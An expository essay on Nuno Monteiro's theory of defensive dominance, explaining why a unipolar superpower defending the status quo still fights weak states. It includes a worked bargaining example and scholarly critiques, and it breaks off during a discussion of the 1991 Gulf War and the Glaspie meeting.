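# Defensive dominance: why a superpower that defends the status quo still ends up at war

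## What defensive dominance means and why a leading state would choose it

Defensive dominance is a grand strategy in which a state with no military equal tries to keep the world's borders, alliances and balance of strength as they are, using force where persuasion fails. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro named the strategy in *Unrest Assured* (2011) and used the term to describe most American policy between the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that even a superpower with these aims ends up in repeated wars with weak states, some of which arm themselves out of fear while others test how much change the superpower will tolerate.

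The argument contradicted a common view that a world with one superpower would be peaceful. Much of the disagreement depends on which states count as powerful and what counts as a change to the status quo, so the definitions matter more than usual.

### A world with one superpower

International relations scholars call a system of independent states with only one superpower "unipolar", and that superpower the "unipole". Monteiro defines the unipole as the only state able to fight sustained wars far outside its own region. It is much stronger than other states but does not control them. A state that could dictate every other state's foreign policy would be a hegemon, and one that ended their legal independence would be an empire. Monteiro excludes both from his theory. Unipolarity also ends once a second state gains a similar ability to fight far from home.

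Only the period since the end of the Cold War meets this definition. Napoleonic France threatened to dominate the European continent but was no match for the British navy, and the United States of the late 1940s faced a Soviet army that was stronger on land across Europe and Asia. Monteiro compares navies to show how different the later period was in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), the book that extended the article. British planners in the late nineteenth century wanted a fleet as strong as the next two combined, whereas the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going war fleets combined. Such figures are now more than a decade old, and Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, already writes of a "post-unipolar" international politics.

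Monteiro divides the states below the superpower into major and minor powers. A major power can deter an attack by the superpower, meaning it has "a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war". In practice, he counts the states with nuclear weapons as major powers: Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The rest are minor powers.

The ranking puts Japan, with one of the world's largest economies, in the same rank as the island of Nauru, and impoverished North Korea in the same rank as China. In a roundtable on the book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why Germany and Japan should rank below North Korea. Monteiro granted that the dividing line was arbitrary but kept it, because his theory depends only on whether a state can project force abroad and whether it can protect itself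 at home. Christopher Layne, another reviewer, argued that China's capacity to defend itself already made it a great power, so the world was not unipolar. Monteiro replied that American leaders had not needed to worry much about Beijing's reaction before they invaded Afghanistan or Iraq. That is a fair defence of the definition for a theory about which states a superpower can attack, but the definition makes the ranking a poor guide to influence in trade or diplomacy. It also means that a minor power can climb a rank by building a nuclear arsenal.

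Most minor powers accept the superpower's preferences. Monteiro calls those that refuse, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, recalcitrant minor powers. In a world with several great powers, such a state could look to another great power for protection. Under unipolarity there is no other great power, so the state can neither deter the superpower nor find a protector. Monteiro calls this position extreme self-help.

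### Keeping, changing or ignoring the status quo

Monteiro distinguishes a superpower's possible strategies by its attitude to the status quo, which he defines as territorial arrangements (the existing borders), political alignments (the pattern of allies and adversaries) and the global distribution of power. Iraq tried to change a border when it seized Kuwait in 1990. Alignments shifted when NATO admitted former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. North Korea's nuclear programme altered the distribution of power, since a country is harder to coerce once it has a bomb.

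A superpower practising defensive dominance tries to maintain all three parts of the status quo. Under offensive dominance it tries to change at least one of them in its own favour. Under disengagement it leaves other regions to themselves and lets other states change what they can.

A superpower counts as defensive in this scheme because of its aim, so it may bomb, invade or blockade to preserve or restore what existed before. Counting the distribution of power as part of the status quo also stretches the idea of defence a long way. A government that builds weapons on its own soil changes the status quo without crossing a border or breaking an alliance. A superpower that wants to freeze the distribution of power therefore has a reason to interfere in what the other government will regard as self-defence.

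American foreign policy writers had debated a longer list of strategies for years, and Monteiro sorts six of them into his three categories.

| Proposal | What it prescribes | Monteiro's category |
|---|---|---|
| Isolationism | Use force only for the superpower's own survival and territory | Disengagement |
| Offshore balancing | Make no standing commitments abroad, but intervene to stop a rival of equal strength from emerging | Defensive dominance |
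| Selective engagement | Intervene in conflicts in strategically important regions | Defensive dominance |
| Collective security | Manage security jointly through international institutions | Defensive dominance |
| Primacy | Use force regularly to advance the superpower's interests, short of empire | Offensive dominance |
| Global empire | Control large parts of the world directly | Offensive dominance |

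Monteiro counts offshore balancing among the strategies that lead to war, although its supporters usually present it as a way of doing less abroad. He does so because an offshore balancer still reserves the right to step in when the distribution of power shifts against it. To disengage by his standard, a superpower must withdraw from every region but its own and end its alliances, security guarantees and forward bases there. If it does any less, recalcitrant minor powers can't be sure it won't come back, so they go on arming. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro doubted that any American administration would attempt this short of economic collapse. If he is right, the realistic choice is between the two kinds of dominance.

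A superpower can also follow different strategies in different places. According to Monteiro (2011), the United States practised defensive dominance between 1990 and 2001 everywhere except Africa, from which it largely disengaged after leaving Somalia in 1994. From late 2001 to 2005 it went on the offensive in the Middle East, overthrowing the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but remained defensive in Europe and East Asia.

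These labels are not fully settled. The 2011 article uses the 1999 Kosovo war as an example of defensive dominance, as does Monteiro's (2013) chapter-by-chapter outline of *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. According to Taliaferro's review, however, the finished book treats American policy in Europe during the 1990s, including that war, as offensive. Whether a superpower is defending or revising the status quo depends on which part of it an analyst looks at and which date the analyst uses as the baseline. A reader who wants to test the theory has to settle both before counting any war as evidence.

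### The expectation of peace

During the 1990s most scholars who wrote about unipolarity asked how soon it would end. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a "unipolar moment", and Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, expected new great powers to emerge and restore the balance. People who thought unipolarity would not last considered it a minor question whether it would be peaceful.

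William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that a unipolar world would be durable and peaceful. Earlier great powers had fought over who would lead the system, but the American lead was now so large that no other state could compete. As Monteiro quotes him, "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone." No other large state could adopt a policy that depended on defeating the United States, so none was likely to invite its hostility. The United States also had the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that kept local quarrels among the larger states from growing. Weaker states would side with the leader as long as opposing it would leave them worse off. Wohlforth thought the main danger to this arrangement was that the United States would decide to stop taking part.

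Wohlforth's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. He wrote in 1999 that it applied less strongly to rivalries between regional powers, and to disputes between a middling state and a weak one with which the leader had no close ties. In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) said he had predicted only the absence of rivalry for leadership of the system and of coalitions against the leader, not an end to all conflict. He conceded that a lopsided distribution of power does not by itself keep the major powers from fighting each other, because that depends on whether the superpower chooses to provide security in their regions. He also conceded that he had not explicitly explained relations between major and minor powers, or among the minor powers themselves.

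Monteiro's theory is an attempt to fill those gaps, and he agrees with Wohlforth more than his article's subtitle, *Why Unipolarity Is Not Peaceful*, suggests. He accepts that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, and that wars among major powers are unlikely as long as the superpower defends the status quo. But he disagrees with Wohlforth about minor powers. They would all comply if each stood to lose too much by opposing the superpower, but Monteiro holds that how much they would lose by opposing it rather than complying varies from one to the next. For example, a government whose hostile neighbour is the superpower's ally has less to gain from complying. Monteiro also asks why the superpower would choose a strategy of engagement and restraint, which Wohlforth took for granted.

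### Why a superpower would defend

The 2011 article explains the choice of defensive dominance partly by inertia. A sole superpower normally emerges from a world of two or more great powers, where it will have acquired allies, and those alliances remain after its rival disappears. The United States came out of the Cold War with commitments in Europe and East Asia that gave it a stake in local borders and alignments, and it could keep those commitments without making a new decision.

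Inertia explains why a new superpower remains active abroad but, as Monteiro acknowledges, it does not explain restraint. He expects the lack of any counterweight to tempt the superpower to remake the system to suit itself. He also expects withdrawal to become more attractive over time, because wars use up strength and build opposition at home. Monteiro therefore gives reasons for all three strategies but no rule for choosing among them.

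In the chapter *The Scope of Unipolar Strategic Choice*, Monteiro (2014) starts from the premise that states uphold the status quo only as far as doing so serves their interests. Each strategy has two kinds of cost. The "conflict cost" is the cost of the wars the strategy is likely to involve the superpower in, and it varies with military technology. The "competition cost" is the risk that the strategy will provoke other states into building forces to match the superpower's. It rises with the benefits the superpower gets from having no equal, since it would lose those benefits if another state caught up. Monteiro expects the superpower to choose the strategy whose benefits most exceed the two costs combined.

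Disengagement has low conflict costs, because a superpower that has truly left a region has little to fight about there. Its competition costs are high, because the major powers left behind will arm against one another, and the forces they build narrow the superpower's lead. Offensive dominance brings more wars than defensive dominance. Its competition costs vary by region, since it will provoke a military build-up in a region that contains a rising major power but may provoke none elsewhere. Monteiro uses this reasoning to explain why the United States turned to offensive dominance after 2001. The September 11 attacks raised the expected cost of leaving the Middle East as it was, and no state in the region had an economy large enough to become a great power in response. When the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan proved costlier than expected, the United States returned to defensive dominance.

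That account fits the record, but partly because an analyst who knows what a government chose can usually find a set of "expected costs" that would have justified the choice. Taliaferro pointed out that the calculation does not explain why, in 2003, the United States attacked Iraq, which was in decline, rather than Iran, which was growing stronger and had an active nuclear programme. Monteiro accepted that a fuller explanation might need to include the beliefs and policy preferences of particular American groups.

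Defensive dominance also has a conflict cost, because it regularly leads to wars against recalcitrant minor powers. Its advantage is in competition cost, but only if the superpower accommodates the economic growth of the major powers instead of trying to contain it. Monteiro (2014), in *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, calls this combination "defensive accommodation" and argues that it is the only strategy with no competition cost.

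Monteiro argues that a major power with a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack and strike back is safe from conquest today, and that a growing economy lets it expect to remain safe. If the superpower threatens neither that growth nor the existing order in the major power's region, the major power has no security reason to pay for fleets and bases on the other side of the world. It gains such a reason if the superpower contains its economy or pushes into its region. Monteiro's main evidence was China, whose economy had grown enormously while its military remained regional and its nuclear force fairly small.

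Michael Beckley objected in the roundtable that China did not want the status quo. Its leaders wanted to change Taiwan's position, win disputed territory from several neighbours and loosen the American alliances off its coast, and its defence budget had grown by 170 percent in a decade. Monteiro answered that only forces able to fight in other regions would end unipolarity, not forces able to keep the Americans away from China's shores. That is true by definition, but it also shows how much the claim of zero competition cost depends on an assumption about motives, because Monteiro says that a state with ambitions beyond its own security might build up its forces however accommodating the superpower was.

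### A changed verdict

Monteiro ends his 2011 article by arguing that both defensive and offensive dominance are "in a sense" self-defeating. Both push recalcitrant minor powers to arm, and the superpower must then either fight to stop them or accept a growing number of states it cannot coerce. He argues that disengagement is the best strategy for a superpower that wants to stay out of wars, although it leads to more wars among other states. In his book three years later, he recommends that the United States adopt defensive accommodation.

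Monteiro still forecasts war in his book. He lists frequent involvement in peripheral conflicts as the strategy's main drawback, and these conflicts arise through the mechanism he described in 2011. But he changed the question by letting the gap between the superpower and the major powers widen or shrink depending on what the superpower does. The 2011 article treats that gap as fixed, so the superpower has no losses from competition to weigh. In the book, disengagement could weaken the superpower's position, and it might reasonably accept wars against weak states to keep that position.

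Whether defensive dominance is worthwhile depends on how the costs of wars on the periphery compare with the benefits of preponderance. Monteiro recommends the strategy when those costs are relatively low. He judged that they were for the United States in 2014, soon after a decade in which, by his own account, such wars had cost more than Washington expected. The strategy also carries an economic risk, because a superpower that accommodates the growth of its largest potential rivals may keep the strongest military but eventually no longer have the largest economy.

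## How defending the status quo can lead to war

The peripheral wars that Monteiro attributes to defensive dominance begin in one of two ways. In the first, a recalcitrant minor power builds up its forces because it has no protector, and the superpower demands that it stop. This leads to a preventive war, one started to keep another state from becoming stronger. In the second, the minor power makes a small change to the status quo, misjudges what the superpower will tolerate, and refuses to reverse the change.

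Both routes depend on how small disputes develop when there is only one great power. Monteiro argues that when there are several, a dispute between a great power and a weak state tends to draw in another great power that sponsors the weak state. With a single superpower, the dispute stays between the superpower and the weak state. This removes the danger of a great-power war, but also a reason for the superpower to hold back. In *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, Monteiro (2013) attributes the frequency of a lone superpower's conflicts to the absence of any equal to restrain it.

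### Arming without a protector

Weak states in any period face much of what makes extreme self-help dangerous. No authority above states enforces their agreements, and no state can be certain of another's intentions. Only the lack of a protector is specific to a world with one superpower.

Monteiro doubts that a nuclear-armed major power would replace a lost protector, because such a state is already safe and has little reason to provoke the superpower on someone else's behalf. It also lacks the forces to defend a client far from its own borders. But he concedes that great powers often failed to honour their guarantees in earlier periods too, so the loss of a protector may be a smaller change than it appears.

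A weak state cannot count on the superpower to remain satisfied with the existing order, because no rival forces the superpower to keep to a defensive strategy. It could go on the offensive, or it could leave the region and expose the weak state to its neighbours. Monteiro's argument holds even if the superpower has no hidden aggressive plans, because the weak state cannot rule them out. The American turn to offensive dominance in late 2001 suggests that the worry is reasonable.

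A recalcitrant minor power therefore tries to protect itself by strengthening its conventional defences and preparing asymmetric methods, such as guerrilla warfare, that let a weaker side hurt a stronger one. Above all, it is likely to want nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, since these would make it a major power.

Monteiro gives three reasons why a superpower that wants nothing from such a state will still oppose its arming. A government with a nuclear arsenal is almost impossible to coerce or overthrow, so the superpower loses influence over it almost permanently. Neighbouring states may arm in response, forcing the superpower to spend more on its own forces or accept a smaller lead. If the defiant state becomes a major power, its success might also encourage other states to balance against the superpower.

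In Monteiro's account, the minor power resists the superpower's demand to end its weapons programme because war would only probably end in defeat, whereas giving in would certainly leave it exposed. This reasoning is incomplete because the two outcomes are not equally bad. A government that gives up a weapons programme usually remains in office, while one that loses a war to a superpower may not. Resistance makes sense only if the government thinks disarmament would be nearly as dangerous as defeat, or if it doubts that the superpower will attack.

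### A preventive war in numbers

War is expensive for the superpower too, so it is not obvious why the two sides fail to strike a bargain. To see why, suppose that a superpower and a weaker rival dispute something, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 a year to whichever side has it. Both sides care more about the near future, so each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The whole stake is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10.

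If the superpower attacks now, it wins the stake with probability 0.95, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1. War is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

If the superpower waits, it can get at most the full 1 this year. By next year the rival will have armed, and from then on the superpower can get at most 0.4 a year without a fight. (This limit holds if the rival expects a 0.3 chance of defeat in a war and a loss of 1 from fighting. It would then expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war, so it would give up at most 4 of the 10.) All the later years together are worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 today, so waiting is worth at most 4.6, which is less than attacking is worth.

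Yet both sides could do better if the rival stayed unarmed for good and kept 0.1 a year, leaving 0.9 for the superpower. The superpower's share would be worth 9, more than the 8.5 it expects from war. The rival's share would be worth 1, while a war now would give it only a one-in-twenty chance of the stake, worth 0.5 before counting its losses. The rival would willingly promise never to arm, but a year later it could raise its share from 0.1 to 0.6 by breaking the promise, and no court could stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise that one of them would later have reason to break. The superpower has a similar problem, since it cannot bind itself to leave an unarmed rival alone.

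Small changes to the numbers can be enough to keep the peace.

| Change to the example | Value of war now | Most that waiting can yield | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 4.6 | War |
| War costs the superpower 5, not 1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Waiting |
| The chance of winning is 0.55, not 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Waiting |
| The superpower can still get 0.85 a year after the rival arms | 8.5 | 8.65 | Waiting |
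| The stake is worth 0.2 a year, not 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | Waiting |

The superpower no longer gains from war once the cost exceeds 4.9. A great power that promised to defend the rival could push the cost above that level, since the superpower would then risk a much larger war. A weak state can sometimes raise the cost without help. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro noted that North Korea, the only recalcitrant minor power to have built a bomb since the Cold War, could do great damage to South Korea. A state with no protector and no means of doing such damage is the most likely target.

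### Why hidden arming matters

The example treats the rival's arming as inevitable, but arming is a choice, and here it provokes a war that the rival will almost certainly lose. Debs and Monteiro (2014) built their theory in *Known Unknowns* around that choice. Scholars had thought that large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth were enough to cause preventive war. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come instead from military investment, which a government can choose not to make.

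They show that there is peace if the investment is perfectly visible. In the example, the superpower would attack as soon as it saw the rival begin to arm, because 8.5 is more than 4.6. The rival knows this and does not arm, so the superpower never has to carry out its threat.

This result does not hold when a government can arm in secret. The political scientist David Lake, whose work on the Iraq War the paper disputed, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the key innovation was a delay between investing in weapons and gaining strength from them. During the delay, the superpower can still attack on favourable terms. A government that hides its programme until the delay is over can have its weapons before the superpower acts. Debs and Monteiro argue that because the superpower knows governments are tempted to do this, it may strike without conclusive evidence that the other side is arming.

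In the example, a small suspicion might be enough to lead to war. If the superpower now gets 0.9 a year, waiting is worth 9 if the rival never arms. If the rival is secretly arming, waiting is worth only 0.9 this year plus 3.6 for the later years, or 4.5. War is still worth 8.5. If the superpower makes the decision only once, it prefers war as soon as it puts the chance of a secret programme above one in nine, when the odds are still eight to one that the rival is not arming.

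Monteiro and Debs explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way. After the September 11 attacks, they argue, the United States was less willing to tolerate uncertainty about whether Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction.

The 2014 paper narrows Monteiro's 2011 claim that war is likely when a recalcitrant minor power arms and the superpower objects. If the threat of war can deter visible arming, then arming leads to war only if the minor power arms in secret or doubts the threat. Inspections could therefore prevent some of these wars, but they are hard for a threatened government to accept because inspectors looking for one kind of weapon also learn where its other forces are.

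### Testing the limits

On the testing route, the minor power makes changes that it hopes are too small to fight over, such as taking a piece of territory, forming a new alignment or modestly increasing its military strength. Monteiro compares these changes to the strategist Thomas Schelling's "salami tactics", in which a state takes one thin slice after another.

The minor power has reason to think this could work, because a superpower will not fight over everything. In the table above, the superpower prefers to wait when the rival's gain still leaves the superpower with 0.85 a year. But the minor power does not know exactly how much the superpower will tolerate, and the superpower may not know either until a case arises. Announcing the limit would prevent some misjudgments, but other governments would then know how much they could take without risk. Monteiro sees such a misjudgment in Iraq's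 seizure of Kuwait in 1990, when Iraq could no longer count on Soviet protection.

A misjudgment explains why a minor power changes the status quo, but not why it refuses to reverse the change when the superpower demands it. Monteiro mentions three possible reasons for refusing. The minor power may still believe that the superpower is bluffing, it may doubt that reversing the change will satisfy the superpower, or it may want a reputation for toughness.

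The testing route has a weakness that the arming route lacks, because a state must want territory before it seizes it. A state that arms out of fear can come into conflict with the superpower even if both want only security. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro criticised theories of great-power rivalry that assume ambitious states, because that assumption makes it "somewhat more trivial" to conclude that they will come into conflict. The same criticism applies to the testing route unless the minor power makes its change for the sake of security. The lack of a protector helps explain why the superpower can reverse the change by force, but not why the minor power wanted it.

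After a war that begins by either route, Monteiro expects other recalcitrant minor powers to conclude that they need stronger forces, and to build them quickly if the superpower cannot fight two wars at once. But a war can also lead a state to disarm. In his reply to the reviewers, he mentioned that Libya gave up its nuclear programme soon after the invasion of Iraq, under an implicit threat of attack.

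### Why a state resists when it expects to lose

A superpower that defends the status quo can end up at war partly because of its alliances. To dominate a region, it needs partners there, and those partners usually have old quarrels with some of their neighbours. When the superpower backs one side, the other side has fewer ways to make itself secure and less chance of a favourable place in the regional order. It therefore has less to lose by challenging that order.

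Monteiro draws on research into the "value of peace", which finds that states accept more risk when they place a low value on the status quo. His examples are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973. In both cases the attackers knew they were much weaker than their targets but found the prewar situation unacceptable. Japan was under an American oil embargo, and Israel had held Egyptian and Syrian land since 1967. Egypt did not win the 1973 war but later recovered the Sinai Peninsula by treaty, so even a military failure can lead to a better settlement.

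These cases show that a weaker state will sometimes attack a stronger one. They are weaker evidence about a world with one superpower, because both wars took place when there were several great powers. Monteiro himself counts Japan as one of them, and the state attacked in 1973 was a regional power.

A state may also refuse a demand because of what it expects to happen after it gives in. Compellent threats, which are meant to make another state act rather than keep it from acting, often fail even though states usually direct them at much weaker opponents. Sechser (2010) addresses this puzzle in *Goliath's Curse*. In his model, the target considers both the thing demanded and the damage to its reputation, because yielding once may make it look likely to yield again.

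In the model, the stronger side can still avoid war if it understands how much the target worries about its reputation. It can demand less or offer something in return until the target agrees. But Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that lead the stronger side to underestimate this worry and offer too little. His example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Moscow demanded border territory and a base and offered other land in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

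A state making a coercive demand has to persuade its target that the target will suffer if it refuses and be left alone if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, because a state strong enough to enforce one demand can come back with another. They conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint if they want their demands to succeed. This is a problem for a superpower practising defensive dominance, since every war it fights to preserve the status quo may make its threats more convincing and its assurances less so.

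*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* tests that argument with a survey experiment, in which a national sample of Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute where China tried to coerce the United States. The results support the theory, but the respondents were citizens of a superpower imagining pressure from a rival. The leaders of a weak state with no protector may reason differently.

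Threats can fail for reasons besides doubts about the future. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) examined cases in which threats or force seemed to make a target more determined, and proposed that honour as well as reputation could explain them. They also considered whether threats only appeared to provoke resistance in some of these cases, for example because something else caused both. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* also attributes many failures to policymakers who mismatch demands and threats, including by making demands so severe that the weaker state would put itself at risk by accepting them. A government that fears invasion could easily see a demand to give up its nuclear programme that way.

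A government that expects to lose a war may still expect to make victory difficult for the other side. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, which is about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Sechser argued that small countries can seriously damage an invading superpower. A government that expects to do so may hope that the invader will reconsider.

Reputation is hard to test as a cause of war. In his 2013 essay on systems thinking, Monteiro discusses a paradox that the political scientist Robert Jervis identified. Leaders who believe that one concession will lead to many more tend to act tough after making one. Their toughness prevents further demands, so concessions seem harmless in the historical record. A historian who finds few cases of weak states losing one thing after another can't tell whether the fear was unfounded or governments acted on it in time.

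In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Layne attributed the concern with reputation to the superpower, arguing that a sole superpower fights small states to show potential challengers that it is willing to fight. Monteiro replied that even a very strong state would rather have a concession than a war, because war destroys resources it could have obtained peacefully. On his reading of Sechser, the minor power's wish to look tough is therefore just as necessary to the explanation. But if the superpower is trying to convince a third country, it may value a visible victory more than a quiet concession, and Monteiro's reply does not rule that out.

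### Why most weak states comply

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro asked why most states without a nuclear deterrent are so cautious. All of them would seem to be in extreme self-help, yet very few defy the superpower.

The 2011 article offers a partial answer. A state that accepts the superpower's preferences gives up some independence in foreign policy but greatly reduces its risk of war, which is a good trade for most governments. Many of them also receive the superpower's protection, so they are not in extreme self-help. On this reading, extreme self-help comes from defying the superpower, not from weakness alone.

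Monteiro conceded that he had no fully developed answer to the question of which states defy the superpower in the first place. He pointed to states whose local rivals the superpower protects, and to governments whose ideology fundamentally conflicts with the superpower's. He left ideology out of the theory because he wanted a simple account that evidence could more easily disprove.

But if analysts recognise recalcitrant states only by their defiance, the claim that such states come into conflict with the superpower is nearly true by definition, and the theory is hard to prove wrong. A fair test needs a way to identify these states before a crisis begins. Rivalry with one of the superpower's allies is a good candidate but far from reliable, because a superpower can have good relations with both sides of a dispute. The United States has long been allied with both Greece and Turkey. Egypt,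 one of Monteiro's examples of a state that found the status quo intolerable, made peace with Israel in 1979 and became an American partner.

Egypt's change of course also suggests that a superpower can avoid some of these wars by making the existing order worth more to a dissatisfied state, as well as by making the consequences of defiance worse. Sechser's side payments work on the same principle. This will be difficult for a superpower that insists on preserving every part of the status quo, since the most attractive payment may be a change to it.

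Geography and opportunity also affect whether a state seeks nuclear weapons. Monteiro noted in 2011 that Cuba and Venezuela were recalcitrant but had not sought them. He explained that neither could begin a programme without inviting an American strike. If he is right, a state can be too exposed to try to arm. The pressure to arm would then be greatest for states weak enough to be afraid but strong enough to have some hope of success.

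### Whether it takes a single superpower

Beckley's objection was more fundamental. He accepted that a weak state cannot credibly promise to stay unarmed and that a strong state cannot credibly promise not to attack it. But he argued that these problems arise between any two states with very unequal power, regardless of how power is distributed among other states. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both clashed repeatedly with minor powers during the Cold War.

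In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he supported this with the history of nuclear weapons. States mostly seek them to counter local threats, which exist with or without a sole superpower. During the Cold War, only some minor powers received a great-power guarantee, and most of those still developed nuclear capabilities or considered it because they feared their protector would abandon them. He added that no state had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991.

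Beckley also argued that a sole superpower has less reason to fight. When great powers compete, a small state anywhere that defies one of them could damage its prestige and help its rival. Without a rival, the superpower is more able to attack the small state but has much less at stake, which could make a promise of restraint believable.

Monteiro agreed that commitment problems are always present in world politics but argued that their severity varies. They are worse when a state has no protector, for two reasons. Such a state gains more security from nuclear weapons, so its promise not to build them is harder to believe. The superpower can also attack it without risking a wider war, which makes the superpower's promise of restraint less credible. Monteiro replied to the point about the lack of new nuclear programmes by arguing that most if not all of the recalcitrant states already had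 one when the Cold War ended.

That reply explains why a count of new programmes would miss the effect, but it also implies that governments wanted nuclear weapons before the conditions that, in the theory, encourage them to. At most, the loss of a protector can explain why some governments persisted. Monteiro attributed one major war in a quarter of a century to the nuclear mechanism, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he classified US strategy in the region at that time as offensive dominance. Some of the best examples of weak states resisting also fit Beckley's view better than Monteiro's, since Finland in 1939 and Egypt in 1973 faced stronger opponents when there was more than one great power.

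The reasoning in the worked example does not depend on how many great powers there are, which is Beckley's point. Monteiro's point is that the number can still change the cost of war. If a protector would raise the cost from 1 to 5, losing that protector turns peace into war. But the number of great powers can also change the value of the stake. If the end of great-power rivalry cuts that value to a fifth, as in the last row of the table, the superpower no longer gains by attacking, even at the low cost.

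Which effect is larger depends on the dispute. A superpower with troops and allies in a region may care a great deal about a small state there, even when no other great power is competing for influence. Monteiro's argument is therefore strongest where the superpower's stake would have been high in any period and the weak state has recently lost its protector. Iraq in 1990 nearly met both conditions.

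## The 1991 Gulf War and the containment of Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, nine months after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Kuwait was a small oil-exporting monarchy with no defence treaty with the United States. In *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, President George H. W. Bush (1990) said that 120,000 Iraqi troops and 850 tanks had entered Kuwait within three days. Saddam Hussein's government annexed the country in less than a week, and the United States went to war to restore Kuwait. Of the wars that Monteiro attributes to defensive dominance, this one had the clearest status quo to defend, because Iraq had annexed an entire recognised state.

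The United Nations Security Council demanded Iraq's withdrawal on the day of the invasion and banned almost all trade with Iraq four days later. In November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union, long Iraq's main arms supplier, voted for all three resolutions.

The bombing began before dawn on 17 January, Baghdad time. At its peak the American force numbered about 540,000, and other members of the coalition supplied roughly 200,000 more. Coalition aircraft made more than 100,000 flights in six weeks. The ground attack began on 24 February and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. About 150 Americans died in combat. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from several thousand to about 100,000.

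### Why the United States fought and where it stopped

In public, Bush presented the war as a defence of principle. The White House's *Message to Allied Nations on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991) called the invasion "an assault on the very notion of international order". In his classified orders, Bush put interests first. *National Security Directive 45* (1990) listed access to oil and the security of friendly states among vital American interests, and *National Security Directive 54* (1991) repeated both on the eve of the war.

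A speaker in a discussion published by Brookings (2012) said that Iraq and Kuwait each had about a tenth of the world's proven oil reserves. With a fifth, he argued, Saddam could have made Saudi Arabia independent in name only. If so, annexing a country as small as Kuwait threatened the distribution of power and the alignment of the Gulf states, as well as a border.

Accounts differ on when Washington decided to fight. Monteiro writes that even American leaders did not know at first whether to intervene, and that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, reportedly persuaded Bush to use force. His source is an interview with Thatcher. The speaker at Brookings denied this, saying that Bush meant it when he declared that the invasion would not stand, and that he held this view from the start. In his address to Congress, Bush said he decided when Iraqi forces moved south and threatened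 Saudi Arabia. Thatcher may have strengthened a view that Bush already held. But in all of these accounts he decided after the invasion, so Iraq could not have discovered a firm American limit in July.

In a 1998 *Time* essay, reproduced in The Memory Hole's *Reasons Not to Invade Iraq, By George Bush Sr* (2003), Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, explained why they did not go on to Baghdad. They had two strategic objectives, "ejecting Iraqi forces from Kuwait and eroding Saddam's threat to the region", and they stopped when they thought they had achieved both. Bush and Scowcroft worried about the long-term balance of power at the head of the Gulf, and neither they nor the region's governments wanted Iraq to break up. They thought an occupation would split the coalition, exceed the UN mandate, and ruin the precedent they hoped to set for dealing with aggression after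 the Cold War.

Here the people who practised defensive dominance come close to describing it, though they were writing seven years later to defend a disputed decision. The administration also had more immediate reasons to stop. According to the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2001), Congress's narrow vote to authorise the war discouraged the administration from considering a wider aim. Huffington Post's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty* reports that the coalition was losing the will to go on by 27 February, when American units were 150 miles from Baghdad. It adds that the allies wrongly believed their bombing had destroyed Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

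The limited aim was also conditional. According to the National Security Archive's *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Directive 54 said that the United States would seek Saddam's removal if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction against allied forces. Bush and Scowcroft did not want to overthrow Saddam themselves, but they hoped a coup or popular revolt would do so. In February Bush publicly urged Iraqis to force Saddam aside. When Shia and Kurdish rebels rose in March, the United States did not help them, and the Iraqi army crushed the revolt.

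### The case that Saddam misread American tolerance

Monteiro attributes the Gulf War to a miscalculation by Saddam, who he writes invaded Kuwait because he was convinced the United States would not oppose him. Much of what American officials said that summer could have encouraged this belief. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991) quotes State Department spokeswoman Margaret Tutwiler telling reporters on 24 July that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait and "no special defense or security commitments" to it. The next day Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, who told him that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. Critics later accused her of signalling that he could invade.

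Glaspie's cable about the meeting weakens that charge. Cole (2011), in *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking*, notes that she pressed Saddam about the Iraqi troops massing on the border and told him that Washington was concerned. Iraqi officials had also already heard the phrase about taking no position. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, found that Glaspie had said much the same to one of them at least twice in the previous week, and that the State Department had said it to Iraq's ambassador in Washington.

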